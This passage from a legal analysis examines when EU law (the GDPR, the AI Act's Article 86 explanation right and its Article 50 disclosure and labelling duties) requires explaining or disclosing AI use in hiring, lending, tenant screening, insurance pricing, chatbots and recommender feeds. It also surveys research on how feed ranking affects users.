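Responsibility for explaining a decision is harder to assign when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. If a bank buys a score from a credit agency, the agency runs the software and the bank decides on the loan. Under the GDPR, the SCHUFA judgment allows the customer to demand an explanation from the agency, provided the bank draws strongly on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", so the agency could object that it took no decision, and the bank could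 object that it did not use the system. A court might reject the agency's objection by treating the score itself as a decision, as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA.

### A recruiter who decides personally

Suppose 60 people apply for a job at one of the group's hotels and the software ranks one of them 41st. The recruiter sees his rank, reads all 60 applications and rejects him. She invites eight people to interview, seven of them from the software's top ten.

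The recruiter had the authority to depart from the ranking and did so once, after considering every application. Her decision is therefore probably not an Article 22 decision, and the applicant has no right under the GDPR to learn the logic behind the ranking. He can still obtain a copy of his rank and score as personal data. Under Article 86 her involvement does not matter, because the hotel group used the software's output to reach a decision. An adequate answer might read:

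> Our software compared your application with the job description and placed you 41st of 60, mainly because you have little hotel experience. Our recruiter saw this ranking before she read your application. She did not invite you because you have not worked at a reception desk and do not speak German, which the post requires. Seven of the eight people she invited were in the software's top ten.

The hotel group could argue that its recruiter relied mainly on the applications. Recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, whereas Article 86 only requires a decision "on the basis of" that output. If the recital set the test, evidence that the recruiter used her own judgement could defeat claims under both the GDPR and the AI Act. But a recital cannot narrow the article it introduces, so a real influence of the ranking on the result should be enough.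 Article 86 would not apply if she had formed her view without consulting the ranking.

The result also changes if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The GDPR then gives this applicant a right to an explanation, because the software alone has eliminated him and 39 others.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Omnibus delayed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right in Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, although Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply to those systems until 2 December 2027.

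Reasonable arguments support the literal reading. The legislators rewrote the timetable in detail and could have postponed Article 86 too. They justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and authorities, but an employer can explain why it rejected someone without either. Article 86 also refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and the annex has no later starting date.

However, Annex III describes the systems it lists as high-risk under Article 6(2), so it does not classify them independently. Ignoring Article 6 would also mean ignoring its filter, so deployers would now have to explain decisions based on clerical software that becomes exempt in December 2027.

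The exemption in Article 111(2) for high-risk systems already on the market is even harder to reconcile with the literal reading. It exempts operators of those systems, including deployers, from everything in the Act except the prohibited practices, unless the design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin to apply. Every ranking tool in use today was on the market before December 2027. The article is not limited to providers and certification, although supporters of the literal reading could cite the recital on this exemption, which discusses only those. The better view is that nobody can yet rely on Article 86.

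The same exemption will limit the right after December 2027. The hotel group will not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 as long as it keeps using an older tool whose design has not changed significantly. The right will therefore apply to private employers only gradually, as vendors redesign their products or launch new ones.

Published guidance gives different dates but hardly discusses the problem. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* both give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but they follow the timetable from before the AI Omnibus. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the AI Omnibus left unchanged the dates of obligations it did not specifically address, which supports the literal reading. AKOS, by contrast, describes the legal framework for high-risk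 systems as postponed. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) set out the new timetable without mentioning Article 86.

### Objections to Article 86

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The first criticism does not account for how many employers and lenders have a person make the final decision, as in the recruiter's case. Article 86 can cover those decisions when the GDPR does not. The second criticism is stronger, because the right is unlikely to cover more systems soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it.

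A deployer can explain only what it knows. The hotel group can describe what its recruiter did with the ranking, but it may not know why the software placed someone 41st. Article 86 could be read as requiring it to explain only the software's "role", which it can do without knowing how the software works, but that would leave an applicant with little to contest. BEUC argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Under recital 171, it should also help them exercise their rights. If the ranking largely determined the result, the reasons for the ranking are among the main elements of the decision, and the deployer should have to give them.

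On this view, a deployer that cannot explain its decisions has bought the wrong tool, since Article 86 makes no exception for deployers whose vendors don't inform them. Large employers can demand better information in the contract, but a small hotel has less bargaining power and may have to rely on the instructions.

An employer that becomes a provider by turning general software into a ranking tool has a stronger claim to information. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team that builds such a tool with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The AI Omnibus requires the original provider of a repurposed system to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified, for instance in its terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

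Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so the logs may be gone by the time someone asks. The logs also need not record the reasons for each result. An employer that wants to answer accurately should therefore save each ranking with the application, along with any reasons the software outputs for it.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 is enforced more weakly than the duties to give notice. An employer that fails to inform applicants under Article 26(11) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, but that maximum does not apply to breaches of Article 86, for which member states must set their own penalties. The Commission's AI Office can fine breaches of any provision, but only for systems it directly supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. People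 can complain to their national market surveillance authority, and A&O Shearman notes that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. Those actions could help people who were refused a bank loan, but job applicants are not normally consumers in their dealings with an employer.

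## Disclosing AI interaction and AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to a system because of what it does, whether or not it is high-risk. Suppose the shoe shop adds a chatbot to its website, generates pictures of its boots with AI, and installs a camera that estimates the age of people looking in the shop window. Article 50 can require a notice, a mark or a label for each of these systems, even though none of them decides whether someone gets a job or a loan.

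The European Commission approved its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before most of the duties took effect. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission intends to revise them as authorities gain experience.

### Four duties and who bears them

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious, or the law authorises the system for fighting crime |
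| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Standard editing, no substantial change to the input, or legally authorised crime-fighting |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is operating | The law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest | Legally authorised crime-fighting or, for texts only, human review with editorial responsibility |

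The provider of a chatbot that also generates images must disclose to users that they are interacting with AI and mark the images as AI-generated. A business that publishes one of those images may also have to label it as AI-generated.

If the shop buys its chatbot, the vendor must build in the notice and make sure it reaches people as long as the product is in use. Article 50(1) imposes no duty on the shop. But if the shop retrains the chatbot on its own data and launches it under its own name, it becomes a provider too.

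The labelling duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever controls the use of AI. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A social network that only distributes other people's deepfakes is not a deployer either, although the Commission encourages it to preserve the labels on them.

A vendor cannot rely on the age of its product to avoid these duties. Although the exemption for older high-risk systems in Article 111(2) refers to the whole Act, the European Commission reads it as exempting them only from the high-risk rules. A vendor whose older recruitment tool interviews applicants through a chatbot would be wise to follow that reading, since adding a notice costs little.

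### When a system interacts with a person

The Commission divides the first duty into four elements: there must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a human.

The first element excludes an out-of-office e-mail or a menu of fixed replies, because neither involves inference. Interaction means a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive. A single question and answer can be enough, and the machine may start the exchange. A gate that recognises faces does not interact with the people it lets through, nor does a spam filter that only collects a user's correction.

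An interaction is direct if the system itself communicates with the person, usually immediately or almost immediately. When an employee asks an AI tool for a suggested reply, checks it and sends it to a customer, the customer is interacting with the employee. But the provider cannot avoid disclosure merely because an employee could have stepped in. If a chat mixes automatic and human replies, the customer must be able to tell which ones come from AI, unless staff properly review the AI replies and send them as the customer's main contact. Nominal human involvement does not remove the duty to disclose, just as it does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

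The last element excludes software that exchanges data only with other software, and factory robots that work in a closed area without human contact.

### When the use of AI is obvious

A provider need not disclose what would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. EU consumer law uses the same test for the average consumer. The provider must first identify the system's likely users, including people outside its target market, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice.

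The European Commission wants providers to rely on this exception only when there is "almost no doubt left" in such a person's mind. Widespread knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game also qualify if every player can tell that nobody else is taking part. A lifelike robot pet and a chatbot on a shop's help page do not qualify.

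The Commission rules out the exception for systems open to the public if their users could include children, elderly people or others who may find AI harder to recognise. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on an average person, since almost any public website has some vulnerable visitors. A court might accept that some public chatbots are obviously AI, but a shop would gain little from winning that argument, because a one-line notice would have avoided the dispute.

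The crime-fighting exception could cover an AI agent that investigators use undercover, if the law authorises this and protects other people's rights. It does not cover a chatbot that the public uses to report crimes, even if the police operate it.

### What the notice has to say

The person must receive the notice by the start of the first interaction, in a form that is clear, easy to distinguish from other information and accessible to people with disabilities. The provider can choose the wording and format, but the guidelines reject several common practices. Applied to the shop's chatbot, they lead to these results:

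| What the shop uses | Sufficient by itself? |
|---|---|
| "You are chatting with an AI system", displayed above the first message | Yes |
| "Hi, I'm Emma, your shopping assistant" | No, because an assistant could be a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No, because it does not identify the chat as one of them |
| "This chat uses an LLM" | No, because it names a technology without explaining that the customer is dealing with a machine |
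| A paragraph in the terms and conditions | No, because customers can easily miss it |
| An invisible watermark in the replies | No, because customers cannot perceive it |

A telephone system should announce at the start of the call that it is an AI. A distinctive tone can reinforce the announcement but not replace it.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled or may form an attachment, for instance with financial advice, complaints or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. But the Commission warns against giving so many notices that people stop reading them.

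### Agents that contact other people

An AI agent can interact with people who never chose to use it. For example, a customer might tell an agent to get a refund, and the agent writes to the shop. The employee who opens the message is interacting with an AI system, although only the customer has a relationship with its provider.

If the provider cannot predict whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. The same applies if several agents divide up the task and only one writes to the shop. The agent should also remind the customer that it is an AI at each new interaction and at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

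The European Commission says the agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This is sensible, because the shop needs to know whose refund it is discussing, but it goes beyond the text of the Act. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. An authority that fined a provider for failing to name the customer would have a weak case under that article alone.

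A sender can falsely claim that a message comes from someone else's agent, so the Commission suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible. It mentions the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store electronic proof of an agent's identity and permissions.

### Marking synthetic output

The second duty requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable format and give people who may encounter the content a way to detect the mark. Providers can use watermarks hidden in the content, metadata attached to the file, or fingerprints that let a tool recognise a previously recorded file.

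The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Robustness matters most in practice, because the mark should survive ordinary changes, such as compression, and deliberate attempts to remove it. Interoperability means one provider's marks can be detected alongside another's. Until common standards exist, providers may use their own detection tools if they work with other providers' tools.

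The exceptions for editing depend on how far the software changes the content. Correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red-eye from a photograph requires no mark, but summarising a text or inserting a person into a picture does. Source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, also need no mark. The Commission also exempts some technical output that stays within a business, and live content that disappears at once, if marking is not feasible and people know that AI produced it.

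People are supposed to receive the information by their first exposure to the content. The European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check the content. That reading is strained, but it is hard to see how else an invisible mark could satisfy the rule. Someone with no reason to be suspicious will therefore learn nothing from the mark.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

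Deployers must tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their emotions or intentions or to categorise them. The camera in the shop window falls under this rule if it estimates the ages of passers-by from their faces. The rule does not cover a chatbot that detects annoyance from the words a customer types, because those words are not biometric data.

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Recital 16 gives the example of a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on themselves.

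A sign that people can read before they come within range of the camera would meet the duty. The sign only has to disclose that the system is operating. The shop has to explain the system's purpose in its GDPR notice, which it can combine with the sign. The duty also applies if the shop records the images and analyses them later.

Telling people that an AI system is in use does not make the system lawful. The Act largely prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and the European Commission treats all other emotion recognition as high-risk. Biometric categorisation requires a notice under Article 50(3) whether or not it is high-risk.

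### Deepfakes and texts for the public

A deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can count as a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. A business that publishes a deepfake must label it in a way that people can see or hear without using a tool, so the provider's invisible mark is not enough.

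The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. This reading suits the rule's purpose, because an invented but realistic person can mislead viewers as easily as a copy of a real one. But it stretches the wording, and a court might limit the duty to content that resembles something real.

Whether one of the shoe shop's pictures is a deepfake depends on how it affects what customers think they are buying. An AI-generated image that makes the boots look better made than they are is a deepfake, and labelling it would not make it lawful if it is misleading advertising. A photograph of the real boots against an AI-generated mountain is normally not a deepfake, unless the background misleads customers about the product.

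Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but the deployer can place it where it does not spoil the work. Only some advertisements qualify for this lighter rule. The European Commission would not apply it to a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer simply demonstrates a sponsored product.

The duty to label text is narrower and covers AI-generated or manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's summary of a town council decision. Ordinary product descriptions fall outside it, but the Commission does not say the same of descriptions with claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. If a shop uses AI to write that its boots are good for the wearer's back, it should therefore label the text or have someone check it.

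Human review removes the duty to disclose AI-generated text only if the reviewer examines the substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publication. Correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after that review.

Text that only one person sees is not published. The Commission's example is a news summary that a chatbot writes for the user who asked for it. Nobody has to label that summary under Article 50(4), even if the chatbot writes different summaries for thousands of other people, but the chatbot's provider must still disclose the AI interaction and mark the output.

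### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a recognised way to meet the duties on marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted it. It has one section for providers that mark content and another for deployers that label deepfakes and texts. It does not cover the disclosure of chatbots, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The Commission has also published icons that deployers may use as labels.

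Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), an organisation can sign either section or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section. Companies that supply AI models or marking technology may sign the providers' section even if Article 50(2) does not bind them. A signatory can withdraw, but then loses the benefits of signing.

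The main benefit of signing is that a company can use the code to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory does what it promised and may take its efforts into account when setting a fine, but signing does not protect a company that fails to mark its output. Companies that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission advises them to compare those methods with the code and expects them to receive more requests for information.

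About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, about half of them small and recent companies. By 18 November, the European Commission's list (2026) had grown to 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, including 56 that had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers, but Amazon was not on the list.

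These figures count promises rather than working marks or labels, and they do not cover the chatbot duty, which the code leaves out. Four months after Article 50 took effect, there is little public evidence of how well companies comply, and no fine under it has attracted wide attention. The AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, while national authorities handle most other cases. A customer who finds an undisclosed chatbot can complain without showing that it harmed them.

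### Where Article 50 stops

The software that ranks the shop's boots falls outside all four duties. The European Commission lists recommender systems among those that do not interact directly with people. Its examples make this clearer than its definition of interaction does, since a recommender also receives input, in the form of clicks, and responds to it. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as helping people recognise AI and reducing the risk of deception. The exclusion fits that purpose, because hardly anyone mistakes a ranked list of boots for a conversation with a person.

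The duty to mark content does not apply to the ranking either. A system that only selects or arranges existing items, such as the music playlists the Commission gives as an example, does not generate synthetic content. If the shop's software starts writing a new description of each boot for each visitor, the provider must mark those descriptions, but still not the ranking.

Even where Article 50 applies, it requires telling people that AI is involved, but not why they received a particular output. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot for winter boots and it recommends a pair. The notice above the chat shows that the recommendation came from a machine, but Article 50 does not require the shop or its vendor to say whether it depended on the customer's past purchases, the boots' waterproof lining or the shop's wish to clear its stock.

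## Which deployments the explanation duties do not reach

The software that ranks the shop's boots is a *personalisation tool*, a system that uses data about a person to select, rank, price or word what that person sees. Operators of such tools nearly always have to give notice but seldom have to explain a particular result. The table below applies the tests from the previous sections to six common tools and to two assessments with more serious consequences. It assumes that each system uses AI and personal data, and that its provider offers it only for the use shown.

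| Deployment | GDPR notice | Article 22 of the GDPR | Annex III of the AI Act | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Yes | No for readers, possibly for people whose posts it hides | No | No |
| A shop's own product recommendations | Yes | No | No | No |
| A streaming service's suggestions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Behaviourally targeted advertisement for ordinary goods | Yes | No, unless it exploits a vulnerable person | No | Not for the targeting |
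| Personalised discount | Yes | No, unless others face a prohibitive price | No | No |
| Assistant that tailors answers to stored memories | Yes | No for ordinary answers | No, if the provider clearly excludes listed uses | Yes |
| Private tenant screening, with a person deciding | Yes | Only if the landlord draws strongly on the score | Yes if it predicts whether applicants will pay, otherwise no | No |
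| Motor insurance pricing | Yes | Yes if software alone sets a prohibitive price | No | No |

Rules for platforms, consumer sales and particular sectors cover some of these tools separately.

### Feeds, shops and streaming services

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a social media feed, because seeing one post instead of another has no legal or similarly significant effect on the reader. The feed does meet the article's other two conditions, since software alone chooses each post and each choice counts as a "decision" under the broad reading the Court of Justice gave that word in the SCHUFA case.

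The same software can have a much more serious effect on the people who write the posts. In July 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on a complaint by Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X, after the platform's software made his account harder to find. The court treated this restriction as an Article 22 decision, partly because he used the account for his work. X therefore had to explain the restriction to him, but readers who never saw his posts had no right to an explanation.

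The shop's recommender is easier to classify because it ranks goods, not people. A marketplace that sells boots by self-employed shoemakers is closer to being high-risk, since Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people for work. The European Commission says in its draft classification guidelines that software for comparing tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader may have submitted one, provided it assesses the offer without in effect selecting or excluding the person. By that reasoning, a marketplace could rank boots by style and price without its system being high-risk, but ranking the shoemakers by reliability would be more likely to count as high-risk.

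Streaming suggestions are the hardest to bring under the explanation duties, because Annex III has no area for entertainment. The argument that the suggestions have a significant effect would be stronger if the viewers were children, although suggesting cartoons would hardly be enough by itself. Using AI to draw a new poster for each viewer would create a duty to mark the posters as AI-generated, but not a duty to explain the suggestions.

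### Advertisements and discounts

It can be hard to tell who owes the notice for a targeted advertisement, because an advertiser may choose its audience on a social network without receiving data about the people in it. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook because it had helped set the criteria for the page's visitor statistics, even though it saw them only in anonymous form. An advertiser that defines its audience may therefore share responsibility for the notice.

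Annex III does not cover advertising for boots, but the same software often places job advertisements. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk even if the listed use is not its only purpose. A network that invites employers to target job advertisements may therefore have a high-risk system, unless it handles those advertisements through separate software or clearly excludes them from the system. Even if the system is high-risk, someone shown the boot advertisement could not use Article 86 to ask why, because no decision with a significant effect has been made about that person.

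An advertiser may have no specific duty to explain its targeting, but stricter rules can apply if the audience is vulnerable. The Article 29 Working Party warned that repeatedly advertising expensive loans to people in financial difficulty may amount to an Article 22 decision. The AI Act prohibits harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, including a person's age, disability or economic situation, so it can forbid such targeting altogether.

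People who do not receive a personalised discount pay more than those who do, but an extra €12 for a pair of boots is well below the Article 22 threshold. An energy supplier that quotes one household three times the usual tariff could meet the threshold, because the household may be unable to afford its energy.

The European Commission would treat pricing software that uses a credit score as high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III only if the same integrated system both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price. If the supplier buys the score and feeds it into separate pricing software, the scoring system is high-risk but the pricing software is not, even though the customer's bill could be the same.

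### An assistant that remembers

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant in March that she is saving for a house. In December she asks it for winter boots, and it suggests only cheap ones. Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure and marking, and the GDPR entitles her to a notice about the use of the stored memory and a copy of that memory. But neither law requires the assistant to tell her that it left out the better boots because of what she said in March.

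The entry for Annex III depends on how the provider presents the assistant. The Commission may treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude listed uses (see the section on classification). High-risk status would lead to documentation and testing, but a suggestion about boots would still not be a decision that Article 86 covers.

A bank's AI assistant is high-risk under the AI Act if it uses its memories of a customer to assess whether she can repay a loan. The European Commission excludes from this category an assistant that helps applicants with the form, even if it tells them how particular answers may affect their chances, as long as it takes no part in the bank's own assessment. A customer could therefore receive a detailed forecast from a system that the explanation duties don't cover, and then a refusal that the bank or the scoring agency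 has to explain.

### Screening tenants

A landlord might use software to score 80 applications for a flat and then choose the tenant herself. The European Commission considers such software high-risk if it predicts whether applicants will pay their rent, although Annex III does not mention private letting. The Commission defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay for services as well as to repay credit, and it counts housing as an essential private service. The software is high-risk even if a credit agency runs it and the landlord receives only the score. As with recruitment, it makes no difference that a person takes the final decision.

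The AI Act's explanation duty does not cover software that predicts only something other than payment, such as whether an applicant will be noisy or move out within a year. Annex III covers public authorities' decisions about social housing, but it lists no comparable assessment by private landlords. A tool that predicts both payment and noise is high-risk because of the payment score, but the Commission would limit the compliance check to that purpose, so the noise prediction could remain unexamined.

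The SCHUFA rule covers some of these tools. If the landlord reads all 80 applications and gives the noise score little weight, there is probably no Article 22 decision. If she almost always rejects people with poor scores, the company that calculates the scores probably makes such a decision, because being refused a home is at least as serious as being refused a loan. The applicant then has a right to an explanation from that company, but may never learn that the company exists unless the privacy notices are good.

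A landlord who lets a single flat is unlikely to be exempt from the AI Act as a private user. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit as professional, and rent is such a benefit.

### Pricing motor insurance

The only types of insurance Annex III lists are life and health, and the European Commission states that motor insurance is outside it. This distinction does not match very closely how seriously customers can be affected. Annex III covers private health insurance even where it only supplements a public system that treats everyone, but omits third-party motor insurance, which drivers are legally required to have. If every motor insurer quotes a young care worker €4,000 a year, she may have to give up a job that involves visiting patients at home.

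The GDPR matters more here. When software sets the premium without human involvement, a refusal or a prohibitive quote is probably an Article 22 decision, which the insurer has to explain. A difference of €40 a year is probably too small to count as one.

Some insurers base their prices on a driving score from another company, which records speed and braking through a phone or a device in the car. Under the SCHUFA rule, that company makes the Article 22 decision if the insurer draws strongly on its score and the effect on the driver is serious enough.

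Adding a benefit to the policy could also change the classification. The Commission counts accident cover as health insurance under Annex III. An insurer that uses the same model to price cover for the driver's own injuries may therefore have a high-risk system, even though the rest of the policy is outside Annex III.

### Why the duties stop where they do

The gap exists partly because Annex III is a closed list based on intended purpose. The European Commission believes this keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems an unnecessary burden. It also means that a system's actual influence may not count, so the rule on elections does not cover a feed designed to keep people scrolling, regardless of its effect on their opinions.

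The threshold of significance has a similar result, because the law applies it to the effect on each person separately and does not add up effects across users when deciding whether someone has a right to an explanation. Suppose a feed changes how one in 1,000 of its users votes. On a platform with 20 million voters, that would be 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Nearly all users would have voted the same way without the feed, and the other 20,000 could not show that it had influenced them.

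The definition of interaction in Article 50 excludes ranking as well. Yet the European Commission says disclosure should also help people judge how far to trust a system and avoid relying on it too much. That concern applies to ranked lists, since people may assume the top result is the best.

Of these causes, the significant-effect threshold is the main obstacle to an individual explanation, because both the GDPR and the AI Act contain it. If Article 50 were extended to rankings, people would learn only that AI had sorted the page. Adding a tool to Annex III would bring documentation and other safeguards, but Article 86 would still require a decision with a significant effect.

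### Parliament's attempt to list recommenders

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some recommender systems to Annex III. Its amendments, published on EUR-Lex, cited how many people use the largest social media platforms and the platforms' influence on online safety, public opinion and elections. Parliament was thus concerned with cumulative influence, which the significance threshold does not count.

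According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the addition covered only recommendations of user-posted content on very large social media platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, classes platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Of the six tools at the top of the table, only the feed could have qualified, and only on platforms of that size.

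Even if the proposal had succeeded, readers would probably not have gained a right to know why they saw a particular post, because Parliament's version of the right to an explanation also required a legal or similarly significant effect. Authorities would have received technical documentation and could have checked the platforms' data, accuracy and human oversight.

The recommenders disappeared from the list during negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. The negotiators planned to discuss the list on 24 October (Council of the EU, 2023) and reached a deal in December, after working through 21 open issues in 36 hours. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, a critical commentary written just afterwards, said that the details of what they had traded were still unclear.

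The final Act does not explain the omission. The most plausible reason is overlap with the DSA, which already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders. While the proposal was still under negotiation, Deloitte (2023) noted that it concerned platforms regulated under the DSA. Recital 118 of the AI Act also supports this explanation, since it says that AI systems built into such platforms are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. But Parliament knew about the overlap, and its own recital presented the two sets of duties as complementary, so the Council's side must have found that argument unconvincing or cared more about other points.

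### How far ranking changes beliefs and choices

The case for covering feeds is stronger if ranking changes what people think. Experiments have produced mixed results, partly because they changed different things.

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to study about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They gave a random group of these users chronological feeds for three months. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking during the study to show less untrustworthy news (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation,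 but do they?*, 2024). The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to the feed's effects at other times.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. If so, studies that only switch an algorithm off can miss influence it has already had.

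For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down their feeds for ten days. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in the US population, but did not establish how long the effect would last.

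Naijia Liu and colleagues found that video recommendations had less influence in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, some of whom received politically slanted recommendations. The recommendations had limited effects on opinions about policy, but participants used the site briefly, so the study cannot rule out slower changes.

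The evidence is clearer that ranking affects what people look at and consume. In *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu (2018) used data from Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had clicked, its position did not affect whether they booked it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Kevin Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that Netflix viewers would watch 12 per cent less if the service recommended titles by popularity instead of by its current method. This figure comes from a statistical model fitted to viewing data, so it is less direct evidence than the experiments with feeds. The study attributed most of the extra viewing to a better match with people's tastes, so watching more is not necessarily a harm.

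Any individual in these studies would find it hard to show a significant effect in the legal sense, because feeling two points colder towards a political party is much less serious than being refused a loan. The same shift across tens of millions of people could matter to a country, but the evidence so far doesn't show that every feed produces it or that it lasts.

### Whether the gap is a fault

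Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) argues in *Beyond the individual* that EU law on AI focuses too much on harm to individuals. Damage to democracy or equality can affect society as a whole even if no one can prove a serious personal loss. She compares this damage to pollution, for which environmental law gives the public information and ways to intervene without requiring each person to show an injury. On this view, a threshold based on how significantly an individual is affected can miss harm to society.

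Sandra Wachter, one of the sceptics in the earlier debate on the right to explanation, argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that Annex III omits several risky uses, including recommender systems, pricing algorithms and most types of insurance. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), she and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed a different remedy, under which controllers would have to justify certain risky inferences before using them by showing that the data are an acceptable basis, the inference is relevant and the method is reliable. This would help the applicant with a poor noise score, but not normally someone who wants to know why a shop showed them boots, because the proposal focuses on inferences used for important decisions.

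One argument for the present limits is that explaining every output would be wasteful. A platform with 100 million users who each see 200 posts a day ranks 20 billion posts daily, and few people would read the explanations. The European Commission also says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from a trade association for technology companies, urged the legislators to keep the Act's duties tied to risk.

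That arithmetic is a good argument against automatic explanations, but a weaker one against answering the few people who ask. Large platforms could probably generate such answers cheaply. A small shop that buys its recommender from a vendor would find this harder, because it may not have access to the reasons for a ranking. It would also have to make sure that its explanations were true, or people using the new right would get false reassurance instead of information.

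A better argument for the limits is that individual explanations would reveal little about collective effects. A user might learn that she saw a political post because she follows the person who wrote it. Even if accurate, that explanation would not show whether the platform was promoting hostile posts to millions of others. Finding that out requires data about many users, which researchers and regulators are better placed to examine. Smuha's argument therefore supports public oversight of large recommenders more strongly than a right for each reader to have a post explained.

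The gap is harder to defend for tenants and drivers. A wrong prediction can leave one identifiable person without a home or unable to drive to work, so the usual objection that the effect is trivial does not apply. An explanation would help that person challenge the prediction. Access to an explanation should not depend on whether the software predicts unpaid rent or noise, or on whether an insurance policy covers a car or a hospital stay.

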